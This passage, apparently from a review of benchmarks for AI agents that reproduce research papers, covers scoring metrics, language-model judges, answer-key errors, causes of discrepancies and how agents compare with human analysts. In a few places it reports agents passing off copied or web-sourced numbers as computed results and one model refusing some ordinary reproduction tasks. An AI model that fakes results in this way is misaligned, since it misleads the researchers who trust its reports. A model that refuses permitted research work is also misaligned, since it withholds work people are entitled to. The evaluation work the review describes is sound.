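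Hu and colleagues score agents by accuracy, the share of papers to which the agent assigns the right reproducibility level. They compare this with the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four levels. Always answering 4 would give a higher baseline of 43%, since 48 of the 112 papers are level 4. None of the agents they tested reached that baseline, including their own improved agent, which scored 36.6%. Accuracy also treats all wrong answers alike, so rating a level 4 paper as level 3 counts the same as rating it irreproducible.

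**Macro F1** is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, with every answer counting equally, so it gives less credit for always choosing the most common one. An agent that always chose level 4 in REPRO-Bench would have an F1 of 0.60 for that level and zero for the other three, for a macro F1 of 0.15.

In ReplicatorBench, the agent's final verdict is whether the new data met criteria that the human team had set in advance, typically a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Nguyen and colleagues score these verdicts with macro F1. Because 20 of the 39 claims met the criteria, an agent that always answered "met" would be right 51% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.34, the average of 0.68 for "met" and zero for "unmet".

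An agent may also fail to reach a verdict, usually because its code doesn't run or it can't find the results. Nguyen and colleagues count this as wrong, which prevents an agent from raising its score by answering only the easy cases. However, this scoring treats an agent that admits it can't tell the same as one that gives a false verdict. Suppose two agents each get 27 of the 39 claims right, but the first is undecided on the remaining 12 and the second gets them wrong. Both are 69% accurate, but a journal editor could rely on every verdict the first agent gave.

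Missing answers had a large effect on measured accuracy in REPRO-Bench. CORE-Agent, the best of the existing agents that Hu and colleagues tested, gave a valid score for 52 papers and was right about 24 of them. They then improved it, partly by telling it to write down a provisional score at the start and revise it later. The new version gave a valid score for 104 papers and was right about 41. Its accuracy over the whole benchmark rose by 71%, but the share of its valid scores that were right fell from 46% to 39%. Much of the improvement came from answering more often. Reporting the number of papers without a valid score, and the accuracy on the rest, would make this clear.

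Even the location of a file can affect the score. Another agent, SWE-Agent, scored 1.8% when Hu and colleagues accepted answers only from the required folder, and 10.7% when they accepted them from elsewhere.

### Choosing between a judge and a program

Language-model judges can assess work that a numerical comparison can't, such as whether a program implements a new training method or whether a result came from the right experiment. They can also read far more than people have time for. A RECLAIM attempt can involve hundreds of steps, and the auditor reads the record in minutes.

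The main objection is that the score then depends on the judge. Starace and colleagues note that their judge is less accurate than an expert and can give different answers when it grades the same work twice. In a related setting, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a test of AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole papers, in which one judging model rated 13.64% of its papers comparable to human work and another rated 81.82%. That is a huge difference, though a good rubric should reduce the problem, because checking one requirement against a log is much less vague than comparing the overall quality of two papers.

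Some benchmarks also test the model they use as a judge, as with o3-mini in PaperBench, GPT-4o in ReplicatorBench and GPT-5.6-sol in *PAPERBENCHX*. A model might give higher scores to work that resembles its own, although none of the three came first overall, and o3-mini had the lowest score in PaperBench's main test. Salunkhe and colleagues avoided this possible bias by using a judge that wasn't being tested.

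Kohler and colleagues doubted that language models were reliable graders, so they scored their tables with a program, which is the right choice when the answers are numbers in labelled cells. A program gives the same result every time, and anyone can see why it failed an answer. An F1 of 0.83 would be far too low for a program that only had to check whether two numbers were equal. But their program can't tell whether the agent calculated a number or typed it in, so they too use a language model to look for typed-in results.

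A benchmark can combine a program with a language-model judge by requiring an answer to pass both checks. In the budget study, the program would check whether the coefficient is 0.18, and the judge would check whether it came from a regression on the data. The judge could then reject a copied number, but a wrong number would fail even if the judge accepted it.

Starace and colleagues expect judges to improve, but switching to a stricter judge would lower an agent's score even if the agent hadn't changed. Old and new scores are comparable only if the same judge grades both sets of attempts, so designers need to keep the code, logs and outputs from each attempt. Salunkhe and colleagues have published their graded transcripts and run files, so anyone can grade the same attempts with a different model and see how many of the 73 reproductions still count.

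## Finding the cause when a reproduction and a paper disagree

Suppose the answer key for the budget study contains 0.18 and an agent gets 0.12. A scorer can measure that gap but can't explain it. The survey weights alone could account for it in seven different ways:

| Cause | What happened | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The paper reports 0.12, but the designer copied 0.18 from another row | The key doesn't match the paper |
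| Extraction | The paper explains the weights, but the description given to the agent leaves them out | The description doesn't match the paper |
| Agent | The description explains the weights, but the agent ignores them | The agent's code doesn't match the description |
| Missing data | The authors did not release the weights | The authors' code uses a column that isn't in the data |
| Vague paper | The authors used weights without mentioning them | The authors' code has a step that isn't in the paper |
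| Defensible alternative | The claim doesn't settle whether to use weights | Competent analysts choose differently |
| Error in the original | The authors gave the weights to the wrong people, and the right weights produce 0.12 | Correcting the authors' code changes the result |

It makes sense to check these possible causes in order, because nobody can fairly attribute the disagreement to the agent or the paper while the answer key might be wrong.

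### Errors in the answer key

CORE-Bench's designers ran every paper's code three times before releasing the benchmark in 2024, but errors in the grading went unnoticed for more than a year. They were found in December 2025, after Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks and told the designers that the agent's scores were too low.

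CORE-Bench's designers checked the answers from Opus 4.5 with Claude Code by hand and regraded eight tasks as correct, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Some of the answers had failed because the grading accepted only one exact value, others because the question had a valid reading that the designers hadn't expected. The designers also removed a ninth task, whose code downloads a data set from a web address that no longer works. These corrections raised the agent's score from 78% to 95% and reduced its failures from about ten tasks to two.

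In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues published a more systematic search. They used Docent, a tool in which language models look through agents' logs for behaviour the user describes. They looked for signs that an agent had done the task properly when the scorer marked its answer wrong, and checked whether it had reproduced the result when the scorer marked its answer right. For every task, they also looked for a way to get the answer from files that existed before the code ran. They then read the logs of every failed or flagged task themselves.

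| Problem | Tasks affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the key contains the lowest |
| Faulty or unclear question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on a test data set without making clear which one |
| Grading error | 7 | The output has a value unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure, and the scorer accepts only the rounded one |
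| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data are no longer online |
| Shortcut | 20 | A file supplied with the code already contains the answer |

Fifteen of the 45 tasks had errors and 20 had shortcuts. Four had both, so 31 tasks were affected. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of these, edited the other 15 and added ten new tasks to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The scorer now accepts several answers to some questions, such as one that asks for the p-value of a particular test when the paper's code prints three.

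If the team had checked only failed tasks, it would have found the errors, which had made agents look worse than they were, but missed most of the shortcuts, which could make them look better. Scores would have risen as a result. The best agents stayed close to the maximum even after the team removed the shortcuts.

Some faults were hard to foresee. The paper gives these examples from CORE-Bench and from a companion set of tasks in other fields:

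- An agent could guess the label of a blue line in a plot because the plotting software assigns its colours in a standard order.
- One question asks for a p-value that depends on random resampling. The authors' script fixes the random numbers at the start, so an agent that reruns only the relevant part gets a different value.
- A question about a classifier has one answer under Python 3.6, which the authors used, and another under Python 3.12 with newer libraries.
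- One answer came out the same in all three of the designers' runs. When several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

The last example shows that three matching runs are weak evidence that code always gives the same answer. If code gives its usual answer 80% of the time, three runs will all give that answer about half the time. When several good agents fail the same task, that is a useful warning, especially if they followed the paper's code.

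These faults had gone unnoticed because weak agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. When CORE-Bench appeared, the best agent solved about 20% of the hardest tasks, and agents often failed because of conflicting software versions. An agent that can't install the software can't produce a correct answer for the scorer to reject. The few faulty tasks were also hard to notice among dozens of ordinary failures, but they made up most of Opus 4.5's failures.

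Correcting the answer key once may not be enough. For the companion set, Nadgir and colleagues started with 30 tasks and had 24 after a first round of removals, edits and additions. They then examined the wrong answers of 12 more agents, found further errors, and removed another five tasks. They expect to keep updating both sets, because log analysis finds only problems that someone thought to look for.

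### Mistakes in extraction and by the agent

If the key is right, the next thing to check is what the agent received. In the benchmark by Kohler and colleagues, this is the extracted methods description. If the description leaves out the survey weights, the agent's code will look careless even though it follows the instructions exactly. All agents get the same description, so an omission should cause errors for most of them. A mistake that only one agent makes is more likely to be its own.

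An agent's mistakes are easiest to recognise when the authors' code is available and the agent's log shows where it departed from that code. Nadgir and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify the 56 failures in 390 attempts at CORE-Bench v1.1:

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reported the wrong measure or calculated it wrongly | 18 |
| Ran out of time after repeated failed repairs | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 7 |
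| Could not install the required software | 6 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 5 |
| Ran out of time because a process was slow | 3 |
| Precision, rounding or format | 3 |

At least 24 of these attempts ended because the agent ran out of time or gave up, so there was no disagreement with the paper to explain. Alizadeh and colleagues similarly suggest that the main obstacle to rerunning social science papers may be fragile software environments rather than the statistics.

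Wrong numbers need closer inspection, because an agent can run the right code and still report the wrong result. In one task, GPT-5.4 calculated all four scores for a method of grouping drugs, then reported the score based on drug sensitivity instead of the one that combined several kinds of data. In another, the data links pointed to a nonexistent folder. GPT-5.4 could have repaired the links, but instead it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

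An agent's result is more likely to be wrong if it rewrote the paper's code. Agents were right in 95% of the 269 attempts in which they found and fixed a specific fault, compared with 68% of the 59 attempts in which they abandoned the code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same in the 26 tasks where some attempts fixed the code and others replaced it, so it probably isn't mainly due to agents rewriting code on harder tasks.

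### Missing data

Data are missing when the authors' code refers to a file or column that the replication package doesn't contain. The authors may have had no right to share it, or may expect users to obtain it elsewhere. Comparing the number of observations can also reveal missing data. If the paper reports 400 people and the released file has 310, changing the regression won't recover the other 90.

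Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read each package's README and list of files, pick out the data needed, and judge whether anything was missing. Because they kept papers whose packages had only some of the data, their benchmark includes cells that no agent could fill correctly. GPT-5-mini can also overlook a file, in which case the agent won't receive it and the data will seem to be missing when they aren't.

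A blank is a better answer than a number for these cells. A number that matches the paper would be suspicious, since Claude Code sometimes copied results from the PDF when it couldn't calculate them.

### Papers that don't fully describe their code

The remaining mismatches are harder because the agent had the data and may have followed the description, but still did something different from the authors. To find out why, Kohler and colleagues trace each discrepancy through both sets of code. GPT-5.4 gets the results that don't match closely enough, finds the lines that produced them in the authors' package and in the agent's script, and describes how they differ. A language model then works through the chain of documents to find where the difference began:

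1. If the paper omits or contradicts what the authors' code does, the model attributes the difference to the paper.
2. If the paper is clear but the extracted description isn't, it blames the extraction.
3. If the description is clear but the agent's code departs from it, it blames the agent.

The model traced over three-quarters of the differences to a specific source. It attributed the largest share to papers that underspecify or contradict their code, and the second largest to agents. Kohler and colleagues call the first category "original error", which is misleading because the findings may be sound. All 48 papers had already passed a check that their code produces the published results. Separate categories cover missing data and causes the model can't identify.

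Two examples concern political parties. In one paper's data, the code for Democrats is 200, but the paper doesn't mention this. Claude Code assumed it was 100 and got a C for the table, while GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold assumed 200 and got a B. In another paper's data, the answers A4 and A5 indicate support for Democrats. Claude Code chose A1 and A2 and got a D, while GPT-5.4 chose A4 and A5 and got a B.

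The third example is an F-statistic that economists use to check an instrumental-variable regression. This method estimates a variable's effect using only the part of its variation that comes from an outside source, called an instrument. The F-statistic measures how strongly the instrument and the variable are related. It has several versions, and the paper didn't specify that it used the Kleibergen-Paap version, which Stata calculates. Claude Code took a different version from a Python package and got a D. GPT-5.4 calculated the Kleibergen-Paap version itself and got a B.

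These examples also show why the number of differences attributed to papers can't be used to measure how well papers describe their methods. Both agents had the same incomplete information, but the system investigates only results that come out wrong. GPT-5.4 guessed the party code correctly, so the system didn't record the gap in the paper. The count therefore falls when an agent guesses better, even if the papers are the same.

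### How far to trust the diagnosis

Kohler and colleagues checked 53 of the differences by hand, from six tables in four short papers. They confirmed 49 as meaningful, so the system is good at finding where the two analyses diverge. It is less good at identifying the cause. The reviewers judged its cause labels correct for 33 of the 49 differences and wrong for 6, and were unsure about the other 10.

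| Cause according to the system | Checked | Correct | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper omits or contradicts the code | 29 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Agent | 13 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Extraction | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The sample contained no cases of missing data, so nobody knows how accurate that label is. The human verdicts are uncertain too. A second reviewer checked 27 of the differences and agreed with the first on only 13 of them about whether the cause was right, mostly because one reviewer answered "unsure" more often. Whether a paper was clear enough is a matter of judgement, since a step that is obvious to a specialist may be one that another reader would have to guess.

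The result also depends on which language model classifies the causes. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reassess 334 differences that GPT-5.4 had classified. GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% of them to the agent, while Claude attributed 44.6% to it. With Claude's figures, papers would still be the most common cause only if they accounted for more than four-fifths of the remaining differences. The ranking of causes is therefore less certain than the finding that many papers leave out necessary details.

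GPT-5.4 might have been lenient towards agents based on GPT models, but the comparison doesn't clearly show this. Claude blamed the agent more often than GPT-5.4 did, by 12.8 percentage points for agents based on GPT models and by 10.7 points for agents based on other models. The 2.1-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −8.8 to 14.1, so it could easily be chance. Claude Code was the only agent that Claude blamed less often than GPT-5.4 did.

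Some labels are also hard to reconcile. One paper on the punishment of corruption used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate step. Several agents replaced the paper's method with a simpler one. The system attributed the discrepancy to Claude Code's departure from the description, but to the paper when GPT-5.3 Codex and others made similar substitutions. The paper and the description were the same for all the agents, so a method clear enough for one should have been clear enough for the rest.

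Changing one thing and rerunning the analysis is a more reliable way to test a suspected cause. If a paper reports 0.18 and the agent got 0.12 without the weights, adding them should produce 0.18 if they explain the whole gap. A result of 0.15 would mean something else is wrong too. The test that gave agents five levels of information about an immigration study worked roughly this way, since the agents matched every odds ratio once they had the original code. Rerunning the analysis can identify the step responsible, but someone still has to compare the documents to decide whether the paper should have mentioned it.

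### When several analyses are defensible

Sometimes the agent made a different choice from the authors and neither choice was wrong. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from Multi100, a project in which at least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues report the results in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*.

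The studies appeared between 2009 and 2018. 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses, for which the project usually paid them $100 each. They had the original paper and the data, but could choose their own methods.

Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about the claim. In the second, they had to produce one statistic that could be compared with a particular result in the paper. For this task the organisers sometimes specified which participants or measurements to use, but never the statistical model.

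| Comparison with the original study | Share of reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 of the original *d* | 34% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 57% |
| Same conclusion | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite conclusion | 2% |

Irreproducible papers probably account for little of this disagreement. The SCORE project had already tried to reproduce the original result in 91 of the 100 studies, and the organisers dropped papers whose results failed to reproduce. Analysts who rated their statistical skills highly were no closer to the published results than the others. Conclusions agreed 13 percentage points more often for experiments than for observational studies, perhaps because experiments leave analysts fewer choices.

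All the analysts reached the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, five out of five would agree for only about 22 claims. So agreement must be concentrated in certain studies, with some claims holding up under almost any reasonable analysis and others depending heavily on the analyst's choices.

The project can't completely separate legitimate differences from mistakes. The researchers who reviewed the analysts' methods didn't check whether the code implemented them correctly. Having the paper may also have drawn some analysts towards the original method, while others may have wanted to find something new. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that an agent has made a mistake just because its estimate differs from the published one.

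### Which value is right

If competent people get different answers, a benchmark designer has to decide whether the ground truth should be the reported value or the range of results from reasonable analyses. Holtdirk and colleagues distinguish close reproductions from robustness tests, which implies that the choice should depend on what the agent was told to do. An agent given the budget study's full regression, including the weights, should get 0.18, but one given only the data and the claim that the explanation increases trust could reasonably get 0.12.

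Scoring the second agent against 0.18 would partly test whether it can guess the authors' preferences. Those preferences might also be biased. In Multi100, the average effect was 0.73 in the original studies and 0.49 in the reanalyses, excluding values above 5. The original authors may have favoured analyses that produced larger effects, or the analysts may have favoured ones that produced smaller effects. If the original authors favoured larger effects, scoring agents against published values would penalise them for making more neutral choices.

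The spread is hard to use, however, because measuring it well takes many analysts. Suppose five analysts reanalyse a study and the benchmark accepts any answer between their lowest and highest estimates. A sixth, equally competent analyst would have a one in three chance of falling outside that range, because each of the six is equally likely to have the lowest or the highest estimate. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 39 analysts for every claim.

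The range can also be too wide. If one of the five makes a coding mistake and gets an effect of 2.0, nearly any positive answer passes, so an agent can make a serious mistake and still get credit. A designer who uses the range needs to check the agent's method as well as its number, and should remove reanalyses with clear errors before calculating the range.

For close reproductions, a third candidate is the output of the authors' code. Kohler and colleagues argue that the code should be the authoritative record of what the researchers did, while the paper explains why they did it. This makes sense when the paper left out or misprinted a detail. But the code can also contain mistakes. If the budget study's code attaches the weights to the wrong people, it will keep producing 0.18, and an agent that attaches them correctly will fail.

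Benchmark designers can avoid some of these problems by removing the ambiguity. If the paper doesn't mention the weights, they can add a sentence about them to the agent's instructions and keep 0.18 as the answer. The benchmark then tests whether the agent can carry out the analysis, but no longer whether the paper explains it well enough. To test both, designers could run the agent with and without the extra sentence.

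### Errors in the original paper

The strongest evidence that the paper is at fault is a specific step that the authors could not have intended, together with a corrected analysis that shows how much that step matters. Failed reproductions alone are not enough, even if several agree, because agents often make the same assumptions. Five agents could all ignore the weights and get 0.12.

To find the cause, an investigator first runs the authors' code on their own data. If the output differs from the published number, the cause could be a misprint, a newer software version or an unfixed random seed. If the output matches, any error must be in the code, the data or the paper's description of them. The investigator then has to show that the suspicious step is a mistake rather than an unusual choice. For example, leaving out survey weights may be a defensible choice, but giving one person's weight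 to someone else is a mistake.

The case that Hu and colleagues described meets this standard. The code had an identifiable fault, because it merged two racial categories and so contradicted the meaning of the variable. Correcting the fault changed the main findings.

A contradiction between a paper and its code is weaker evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, includes an expert's account of one such case. The manuscript described 1,000 random rounds of cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from it. An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 read the Python code and found that it ran only 68 fixed rounds, one for each brain region. The manuscript also referred to nine predictors but listed only seven, and the code used seven.

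If the expert's account is right, the manuscript described its method incorrectly. Its results could still be right, since 68 fixed rounds could be a good test. Someone would have to run the 1,000 random rounds and compare the results to find out whether the difference matters.

A paper's authors can often identify the cause of a disagreement, because they know what they meant to do. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an earlier project, Artisan, in which authors confirmed discrepancies between their papers and their code and repaired the errors. At MLSys 2026, a machine learning conference, authors fixed or clarified problems that an agent had found, and the agent then checked their responses. An admission of error is strong evidence, but a denial is weaker because authors have a reason to defend their work.

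An agent's objections to a paper are only leads until someone confirms them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. This could mean that errors are common in the field, that the papers are vague, or that the agent misunderstood them. The same survey cites a test in which automated checkers caught nearly all deliberately inserted execution failures when they had the logs. They caught fewer inconsistencies between papers and code, which are usually what one must check to show that a paper is at fault.

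When someone confirms an error in a paper, the benchmark designer can keep both the published and corrected values in the answer key. For the budget study, an agent that gets 0.18 has repeated the published analysis, including its mistake. An agent that gets 0.12 and identifies the misplaced weights has found the error, but it would be marked wrong if the key contained only the published value.

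## How agents and people have scored

The strongest agents now get nearly all the answers right when they rerun working code, but far fewer when they have to write the code themselves. The table shows the best result on each benchmark and the model that achieved it, because some of these models are now old.

| Task | Benchmark | Best agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code | CORE-Bench v1.1, June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent | 100% of papers with every answer right |
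| Rerun the authors' code | SocSci-Repro-Bench, June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 93.4% of questions, 78.0% of papers |
| Write the code from a methods description | Kohler and colleagues, Apr 2026 | GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 91% of signs |
| Test a claim on the data | Holtdirk and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 34% of effect sizes within 0.05, 81% of conclusions |
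| Reproduce a machine learning result from whatever its authors released | RECLAIM, Sept 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% of papers |
| Build a physics simulation from the paper | PRBench, Mar 2026, Qiu and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 34% with partial credit, no complete successes |
| Build an experiment in specialist software | *PAPERBENCHX*, Oct 2026 | GPT-6-Astra in Codex | 59.08% with partial credit, 13.98% of tasks completed |
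| Rate a paper's reproducibility | REPRO-Bench, July 2025, Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o in REPRO-Agent | 36.6% of ratings |
| Decide whether a claim replicates | ReplicatorBench, Feb 2026, Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5 | 76.9% of verdicts |

### Rerunning the authors' code

In 2024, the best agent completed 21% of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scored 36% and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) scored 51%. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 78%, which rose to 95% after the designers corrected the grading. Running the whole benchmark cost $412 with Opus 4.1 and $87 with Opus 4.5, before any discounts for repeated input.

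Nadgir and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and settings on the corrected version 1.1, and 12 scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, and several GPT models missed only one. These scores are too close to rank, because with so few tasks, an agent that gets 38 right could have a true success rate from 87% to 99.5%.

They also tested 12 configurations of Codex on the companion set of 19 tasks, mostly in engineering and physics. Scores ranged from 84% to 100%, so the ability to rerun code seems to carry over to other fields. These scores may be slightly too high, however, because the team removed five tasks after seeing failures in 12 runs, apparently the same runs it then scored.

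On SocSci-Repro-Bench, where the packages are messier, Claude Code got 93.4% of the questions right, compared with 62.1% for Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, while Claude Code answered them all. Alizadeh and colleagues put Codex's accuracy at 75.5% on the questions it did answer, so unanswered questions account for less than half of the gap between the agents.

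Codex failed to answer 38.9% of questions on papers that used Stata, its highest rate for any language, probably because it had to translate the code into R. Its accuracy was lowest on Python papers, at 40.0%, compared with 100% for Claude Code. Only four of the 54 papers used Python alone, so this result may reflect those papers more than the language.

### Writing the analysis from a description

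Kohler and colleagues tested agents without giving them the original code. Their best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, produced coefficients with the same sign as the published ones 91% of the time, and over 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. More than half of the weakest agent's coefficients were that close.

Scores for whole papers were much lower. No agent earned an A on more than about a fifth of its papers, although the best agent earned an A or a B on 63%. An agent can get every sign right and still miss the 2% margin that an A requires, for example by choosing a slightly wrong sample.

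No agent was best at everything. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 filled in the most cells, 90%, while the open-weight model GLM-5 in OpenCode filled in 66%. Any two agents' grades on the same paper matched only 33% to 55% of the time. A low grade from one agent is weak evidence that a paper is hard to reproduce, because another agent may do well on it.

Holtdirk and colleagues found a similar difference between broad agreement and exact numbers. Their headline results, 80% of conclusions and 24% of effect sizes, come from Claude Opus 4.7, which scored lowest of the three models they tested:

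| Model | Within 0.05 of the published *d* | Within 0.20 | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 58% | 81% |
| GLM-5.1 | 31% | 55% | 83% |

GLM-5.1 did well even though it has open weights and can't look at figures. The largest gap between models is ten percentage points, which is about equal to the margin of error if the models are treated as separate samples. All three models matched conclusions more often than effect sizes, and this gap is much larger than the one between models. Part of it comes from the scoring, because the matching conclusion is much easier to guess than an effect size.

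### Reproducing whole experiments

In RECLAIM, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. Muse Spark 1.2 scored best without code, reproducing five of those 33 papers, one more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across all four agents and all three tiers, the success rate was 18%.

These agents often got at least a verified partial result. Among the 33 papers without weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 22 and Muse Spark 1.2 for 23. The agents rarely ran out of computing time, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. More often, they wrote a method themselves and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers, which was the main failure in 63 of the 400 attempts. At least 58 of the 73 successful attempts ran the authors' main script, compared with 160 of the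 299 failures that Salunkhe and colleagues classified.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. RECLAIM's 41% therefore reflects what cheaper models could do in 2026, not the limit for AI agents. The project spent $4,835, or about $66 for each confirmed reproduction.

PRBench gives agents no code. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34%, and the four open-weight models scored between 18% and 21%. Qiu and colleagues ran each agent three times on all 30 tasks, and no run met their standard for a complete reproduction.

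*PAPERBENCHX* includes much newer models, and the results are higher but follow the same pattern. GPT-6-Astra averaged 59.08% on the rubrics but scored above 90%, which counts as a full reproduction, on only 13 of the 93 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 58.17% and fully reproduced 12. Claude Opus 5 took over the 11.83% of tasks that Fable 5.1 refused, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects Opus 5's work. On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents achieved a full reproduction.

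The agents scored lowest on the last stage, showing that the output supported the paper's claim. They averaged 43% on it, compared with about 62% on each of the earlier stages, building the scientific model and running it. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both earlier stages, only 53 were full reproductions. Average scores by field ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

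### Judging whether a finding holds up

On REPRO-Bench, the best existing agent gave 21.4% of papers the right rating, and Hu and colleagues' improved agent reached 36.6%. Always giving the top rating would have scored higher. All of these agents used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and many of their mistakes were basic. The most common reason they rated a sound paper as irreproducible was that they couldn't find a file in a different folder. When they rated an irreproducible paper as sound, they had both read the code and compared the results in only 42% of cases.

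Agents have since become much better at finding files and running code, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current agent could do. A current agent would probably make fewer false accusations. It is less clear whether it would also catch more of the bad papers, because code can run without errors and still contain a miscoded variable.

On ReplicatorBench, GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of 39 claims, with a macro F1 of 76.9. The older o3 got 26 right and GPT-4o got 24. GPT-5-mini got 19, one fewer than an agent would get by always answering "met". With only 39 claims, GPT-5's true accuracy could be from about 62% to 87%, and its lead over o3 could be due to chance.

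GPT-5's result also depends on the materials Nguyen and colleagues supplied. Its verdicts matched the human ones less often when it had the data but no code. When it had to search the web for new data, it found at least one of the human team's sources for 12 of 19 studies, and all of them for only three. An agent that had to do the whole replication alone would probably do considerably worse than 77%.

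### The same model in different scaffolds

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent, the designers' own scaffold, and 78% in Claude Code. Neither score includes the later regrading. The designers write in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that they don't know why the gap was so large. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models may have hindered a stronger one. Opus 4.1 scored higher in CORE-Agent (51%) than in Claude Code (42%).

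The gap for Opus 4.5 was much smaller on version 1.1:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

Opus 4.5's score with CORE-Agent almost doubled, from 42% to 82%. Corrections to the tasks and grading probably explain some of the increase, and changes to the scaffold's settings may explain more. Either way, the well-known comparison of 42% with 78% overstates how much Claude Code helps this model on a sound test. The effect for GPT-5.4 is still very large. Some of the other differences in the table are less certain because the models were not always run at the same reasoning setting.

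The scaffold affects how a model looks for answers and which tasks it solves. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read answers from images of figures in 56% of its attempts, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading figures usually worked after the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds.

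No scaffold is best on every benchmark either. GPT-5.4 did worse in OpenCode than in Codex on version 1.1, but Kohler and colleagues found that it did better in OpenCode when it had to write the analysis itself. In their test, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode made more than twice as many tool calls as the other agents, took longer and cost more, so some of its advantage may have come from doing more work. On PRBench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34% in Codex and 28.5% in OpenCode.

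### People compared with agents

The largest comparison with human analysts covers 82 of the studies that Holtdirk and colleagues used. The human results come from the Multi100 project.

| Agreement with the published result | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

The agent and the human analysts had different instructions, so Holtdirk and colleagues do not conclude that the agent is better. The human analysts could choose any defensible analysis, whereas the agent had to test one claim using the paper and the data, which may have kept it closer to the published method. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones and 0.11 with those of the human analysts. Staying close to the published analysis is not a sign of skill if that analysis was a questionable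 choice.

The human percentages also depend on how one counts the reanalyses. Multi100 counts each one separately in its own figures (34% within 0.05 and 74% with the same conclusion), whereas Holtdirk and colleagues combine the analysts into one human result per study. This probably explains most of the difference, because one stray estimate can pull an average away from the published value, but one analyst who disagrees may not change the majority conclusion.

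In machine learning, Alizadeh and colleagues cite an early 2025 comparison from PaperBench in which human experts scored 41% and the best agent scored 27%. Since people also score far below 100% on such tasks, an agent's low score is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would score in the same time.

### Working with an AI system

Two randomised experiments tested whether AI helps people reproduce papers, with different results. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger one, which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal supervision. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose up to two robustness checks.

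The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91%, and the teams led by ChatGPT 37%. Assistance therefore gave no measurable benefit, and the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. The teams led by ChatGPT also took longer and proposed weaker robustness checks.

These events took place between February and November 2024, when the best agent on CORE-Bench completed about a fifth of the hardest tasks. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues say the 37% is probably a lower bound on what AI can do. Their result on error detection may hold up better, because people can rely too much on an assistant however capable it is. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with current agents.

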